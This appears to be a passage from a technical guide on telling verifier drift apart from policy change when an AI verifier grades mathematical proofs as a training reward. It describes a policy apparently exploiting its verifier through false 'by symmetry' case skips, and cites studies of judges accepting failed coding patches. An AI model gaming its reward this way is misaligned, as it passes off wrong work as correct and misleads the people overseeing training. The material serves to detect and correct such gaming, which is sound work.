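| New verifier | 0.94 | 0.85 |

As Fiedler notes, rerunning a judge on a labelled set needs no new labels, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on which verifier checks it. Here the two extra results take 600 verifier calls.

Without the old verifier the team can't obtain the 0.81, so it should run the outgoing version on the newest batch before switching.

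There are two ways to divide the 7 points. If the verifier changes first, agreement rises by 2 points, from 0.92 to 0.94, and the change of policy then lowers it by 9. If the policy changes first, agreement falls by 11 points, from 0.92 to 0.81, and the new verifier then recovers 4. The answers differ because the new verifier's advantage is 2 points on the old proofs and 4 on the new ones. The difference between these advantages is the interaction:

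0.85 − 0.94 − 0.81 + 0.92 = +0.02

Economists face the same choice when they divide a change between two causes. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, recommends reporting the interaction separately. Here that gives +2 for the verifier, −11 for the policy and +2 for their joint effect. Naszodi compares a joint effect to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. The choice can change the conclusion. In Naszodi's data on Romanian couples between 1977 and 2011, changing preferences substantially reduced the share of partners with equal education, but adding the interaction to this effect made it negligible.

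Averaging the two orders, which gives the Shapley value, would attribute +3 to the verifier and −10 to the policy. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that averaging loses information when the two orders give opposite signs. If the new verifier had scored 0.79 on the new proofs, it would be 2 points better than the old verifier on the old proofs and 2 points worse on the new ones. The average would be zero, even though the team would have good reason to switch back.

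It is easier to decide what to do by starting from the current agreement of 0.85 and changing only the verifier or only the policy. Restoring the old verifier would lower agreement to 0.81, so the team should keep the new one even though overall agreement fell. Restoring the old policy would raise agreement to 0.94 but would also discard whatever the policy has since learned.

The policy effect is less precise than the verifier effect because it compares different proofs. The 9-point fall has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. If the new verifier corrects 18 of the old one's errors on the new proofs and makes 6 others, its 4-point gain has a margin of about 3 points. If it corrects 10 errors and makes 4 others on the old proofs, the 2-point interaction has a margin of about 4 points and may be due to chance.

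The team should also fill in the table separately for sensitivity and specificity, partly because a changing mix of correct and wrong proofs can change overall agreement on its own. Suppose 120 proofs in each batch are wrong and sensitivity is 0.95 throughout. The old and new verifiers then have specificities of 0.875 and 0.925 on the old proofs, but 0.60 and 0.70 on the new ones. The policy effect on specificity is at least 22.5 points, far larger than the fall in agreement.

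### How much an unchanged verifier's errors can vary

Effects of this size occur in practice. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026), by a different author from *Who Drifted*, tested three unchanged judges on patches from 35 configurations of one coding agent. Each configuration attempted the same 250 software issues, and the issues' tests determined whether a patch worked. Depending on the configuration, GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed patches, and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95%. On the same issues, the judges accepted more failed patches from stronger configurations, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. Eight configurations of another coding system showed the same pattern.

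These were public benchmark submissions, not policies trained on the judges' verdicts, so a fall in specificity alone doesn't prove that a policy has learned to exploit the verifier.

The tests were sometimes wrong too. In a sample of failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, a separate model disagreed with 23% of the test results. But the rate was no higher for stronger configurations, so test errors probably don't explain the pattern.

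### What to do for each combination of results

The table below applies to J, or preferably to each error rate separately. "Steady" means the 95% interval for the change includes zero and is narrow enough to rule out any change the team would act on. If the interval is wider than that, the team needs more labels before it can use the table.

| Frozen | Rolling | Likely causes | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
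| Steady | Steady | The verifier still works, or never did | Look at the level of J as well as its trend | Continue if J is high enough; otherwise repair the verifier |
| Steady | Falling | The policy's errors are harder to catch, the problems are harder, or the labels are stricter | Regrade old proofs blind, compare problems of equal difficulty and read the false acceptances | Pause training and repair the verifier if it rewards a common flaw; otherwise label more |
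| Steady | Rising | The policy's errors are easier to catch, the problems are easier, or the labels are more lenient | Regrade old proofs blind and compare problems of equal difficulty | Continue, but label more before reporting an improvement |
| Falling | Steady | The new verifier is worse on old kinds of proof, or follows a new guideline | Run the old verifier on current proofs and regrade some frozen ones | Restore the old verifier if it does at least as well on current proofs; rebuild the frozen set if the guideline changed |
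| Falling | Falling | The verifier got worse, and the policy may have changed too | Run both verifiers on both sets | Restore the old verifier if it does better on current proofs; pause training if a large policy effect remains |
| Falling | Rising | The new verifier suits current proofs but misses old flaws, or the guideline changed | Test it on archived exploits and regrade some frozen proofs | Repair the verifier if it accepts old exploits; rebuild the frozen set if the guideline changed |
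| Rising | Steady | The improvement affects only old kinds of proof, or the verifier has seen the frozen proofs | Search its training data and prompts for them | Keep the verifier if the search finds nothing; otherwise rebuild the frozen set |
| Rising | Falling | The new verifier has a new weakness, or the policy changed more than the verifier improved | Run both verifiers on both sets and search for leaked proofs | Pause training and repair the verifier; rebuild the frozen set if proofs leaked |
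| Rising | Rising | The verifier improved, or the team tuned it on both sets | Label a new random batch | Keep the verifier if the gain holds |

When both results fall, the automated rule in *Who Drifted* attributes the change to the judge if the two alarms go off close together. Running both verifiers on both sets can show whether the policy contributed.

Huang and colleagues studied a fine-tuned verifier whose frozen result rose while its rolling result fell. It improved on stored answers but failed in training. On a second mathematics dataset, using it lowered the policy's average score from 58.7 to 55.5.

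Teams need to check the level of J because raw scores alone can hide a verifier that doesn't work at all. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a deployed judge that people had treated as working because it always returned a score. In 9 of 37 configurations, it gave the same score at all four levels of imbalance in the data it was assessing, while two larger judges' scores varied across the same inputs. The paper suggests removing the property a judge is supposed to measure and checking whether its score changes. On labelled items, a judge that fails in this way has a J of zero.

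A falling result can also mean that the verifier and the labels apply different standards. Jiapeng Li had GPT-6 Sol judge customer-service conversations from a benchmark with its own success measure. By that measure, GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the judge put GPT-4o 18 points ahead. The service rules prohibited agents from calling a tool and answering the customer in the same turn. Claude often did both, which the benchmark's measure ignored. The judge cited this rule in almost a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations, but in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. A team has to decide which standard it wants before repairing the verifier.

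### A training run with four checkpoints

Suppose the mathematics team uses its verifier as the reward and labels 216 random proofs at each of four checkpoints. Its frozen set has 100 proofs, 40 of them wrong. The table shows specificity on both sets and sensitivity on the rolling one, with 95% intervals. Sensitivity on the frozen set stays close to 0.90.

| Checkpoint | Frozen specificity | Rolling specificity | Rolling sensitivity | Accepted | Correct |
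|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30/40 = 0.75 (0.60–0.86) | 65/86 = 0.76 (0.66–0.83) | 117/130 = 0.90 (0.84–0.94) | 64% | 60% |
| 2 | 26/40 = 0.65 (0.50–0.78) | 62/84 = 0.74 (0.64–0.82) | 119/132 = 0.90 (0.84–0.94) | 65% | 61% |
| 3 | 30/40 = 0.75 (0.60–0.86) | 50/96 = 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 109/120 = 0.91 (0.84–0.95) | 72% | 56% |
| 4 | 31/40 = 0.78 (0.62–0.88) | 61/80 = 0.76 (0.66–0.84) | 120/136 = 0.88 (0.82–0.93) | 64% | 63% |

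At checkpoint 2, the verifier rejects four fewer wrong proofs in the frozen set. The team finds no change to the verifier in its records, so it runs three more passes. These average 30 rejections, which shows that the drop was a false alarm. When Jiapeng Li had three judges assess 100 patches a second time, they repeated 86%, 87% and 91% of their verdicts. If a verifier repeats 90% of its verdicts, a drop of four or more between two passes over 40 wrong proofs happens by chance about 4% of the time.

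The team compares four rates with their starting values at three later checkpoints, making 12 comparisons. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Rerunning the verifier takes much less work than restoring an old version unnecessarily.

At checkpoint 3, the frozen result is back to normal, but specificity on current proofs has fallen by 22 points since checkpoint 2, with a 95% interval from 8 to 35. The policy's acceptance rate has risen by 7 points even though fewer of its proofs are correct, a drop that could be chance. The mathematicians blindly regrade 30 frozen proofs and find no shift in their standard, and the fall in specificity remains when the team compares problems of equal difficulty. They then read the 46 false acceptances. In 28 of them, the proof skips a case by wrongly claiming that it follows "by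 symmetry", compared with 3 of 21 at checkpoint 1.

The team pauses training. A frozen set ten times as large would have given no warning, because the policy rarely made this mistake when the team built the set.

### Why proofs used for repair can't test the repair

Before anyone worked on the verifier, the team randomly assigned half of checkpoint 3's wrong proofs to repair and half to testing. Each half had 48 proofs, and the verifier had rejected 25 of them. The team then fine-tuned the verifier on the repair half and added a warning about symmetry to its prompt.

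The repaired verifier rejects 47 of the 48 repair proofs, or 98%. On the test half it rejects 36 of 48, or 75%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 85%. The verifier may have reached 98% by learning to recognize false symmetry claims or by learning the particular repair proofs.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports an extreme case of this, in which image and language models trained directly on test items scored between 98.9% and 100% on them.

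They also studied a milder kind of reuse, in which researchers use the test set only to choose between settings. Choosing among 30 settings this way inflated the results, but for 20 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings hardly changed when every model had the same advantage. In many runs, choosing on the test set led to the same settings as choosing on a separate validation set, so it gave no advantage.

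The mathematics team can do less of this because its test half is small. Suppose it tries ten prompts, each with a true specificity of 0.75, and picks the one that does best on the 48 test proofs. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 0.85 on average. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.8, it will score about 0.79. The team can use the test half to choose a prompt, but it needs new proofs to estimate how good that prompt is.

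Repairing a verifier can also make it worse on cases it used to judge correctly. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) updated a judge with four batches of new labels, then tested it on two other sets, one of 2,634 earlier items to see what it had retained and one of 894 later items to see how it handled new cases. In a separate experiment, their updated judges did better on four public benchmarks but lost accuracy on safety questions in RewardBench 2. The mathematics team should therefore run the repaired verifier on its frozen set and archive, and check that it still accepts correct proofs.

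Another option is to replace the verifier with a stronger one, which doesn't use up any labelled proofs. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge reduced wrong credits but didn't eliminate them. Before training, it had agreed with the reference panel 92% of the time, compared with 76–82% for the weaker one. It was also much more expensive to run.

After these checks, the team goes back to the policy saved at checkpoint 2 and trains it with the repaired verifier. At checkpoint 4, specificity on a new random batch is 0.76. The interval still allows for a loss of several points since checkpoint 1, but the large fall no longer appears.

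### Does a second set matter more than refreshing the first?

In *Your Gold Eval Set Has Drifted* (tianpan.co, April 2026), the practitioner Tian Pan argues that teams worry too much about how often to refresh their main test set, and calls refresh frequency "the wrong knob". Pan would keep that set for comparing releases and continuously build a second, "shadow" set from recent traffic. Disagreement between the two would show that something had shifted. Pan argues that people who refresh a set tend to add items like those already in it, which leaves their blind spots in place, and that one set can't both stay stable for comparisons and keep up with current use. This is an opinion from experience, and Pan gives no data.

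The second reason is convincing. The team found the problem at checkpoint 3 because it had two separate results, and combining old and new proofs into one score would have made the problem harder to see. The first reason supports random sampling more than it supports a second set, since the same people could choose the items for both. Pan recommends sampling each type of use separately so that rare types aren't missed, but the team must then record the selection probabilities and weight the results.

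Pan's design needs two changes before it can test a verifier. Pan would grade both sets with the same evaluators, which may be model judges. That makes sense for testing a product, but a policy that exploits a judge would pass a shadow set graded by that judge. Judges used alone can mislead even when no policy exploits them. Jiapeng Li compared 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions with three judges, and in 8 of the 60 comparisons the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests couldn't confirm. Adding the judges' verdicts to test results on 80 issues narrowed the interval by only about 5%. The rolling set therefore needs expert labels.

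Pan also says a shadow set shouldn't decide whether a release goes ahead, because nobody has checked its items carefully enough. But when the verifier supplies the reward, a clear fall in its performance on a properly labelled random batch is a good reason to stop training. The main set also needs rebuilding occasionally, when the guideline changes or the set's proofs leak.

### What an outside reviewer should ask to see

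A reviewer who sees only "the verifier is 85% accurate" can't tell which proofs, labels or policy the figure describes. To judge such a claim, a reviewer should ask for:

- The versions of the trusted set, verifier, policy and guideline behind each result, with dates. The reviewer also needs a list of any trusted proofs that the team used to train, prompt or repair the verifier.
- The probability with which the team selected each proof. Results on archived exploits and constructed cases should appear separately.
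- The source of the labels, including whether experts or a model gave them, whether the labellers had seen the verifier's verdict, and how often two experts agreed.
- Sensitivity and specificity on the current policy's outputs, with the number of correct and wrong outputs and a 95% interval for each. Fiedler adds that a report should state what its intervals cover, such as the choice of items or the variation between runs. Error rates from an earlier version are a poor substitute. When Jiapeng Li used the previous version's rates to correct the next version's score, 59 of the 60 comparisons got worse, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.
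- The reason for each refresh and each removed proof, written down before the team saw how the change affected the score. A dated file on the team's own server is weak proof of this. Jiapeng Li kept the study plan in a private repository and acknowledges that its history can't independently establish that the plan came first. A team can avoid this problem by sending each plan to the reviewer before it runs the verifier on the new set.
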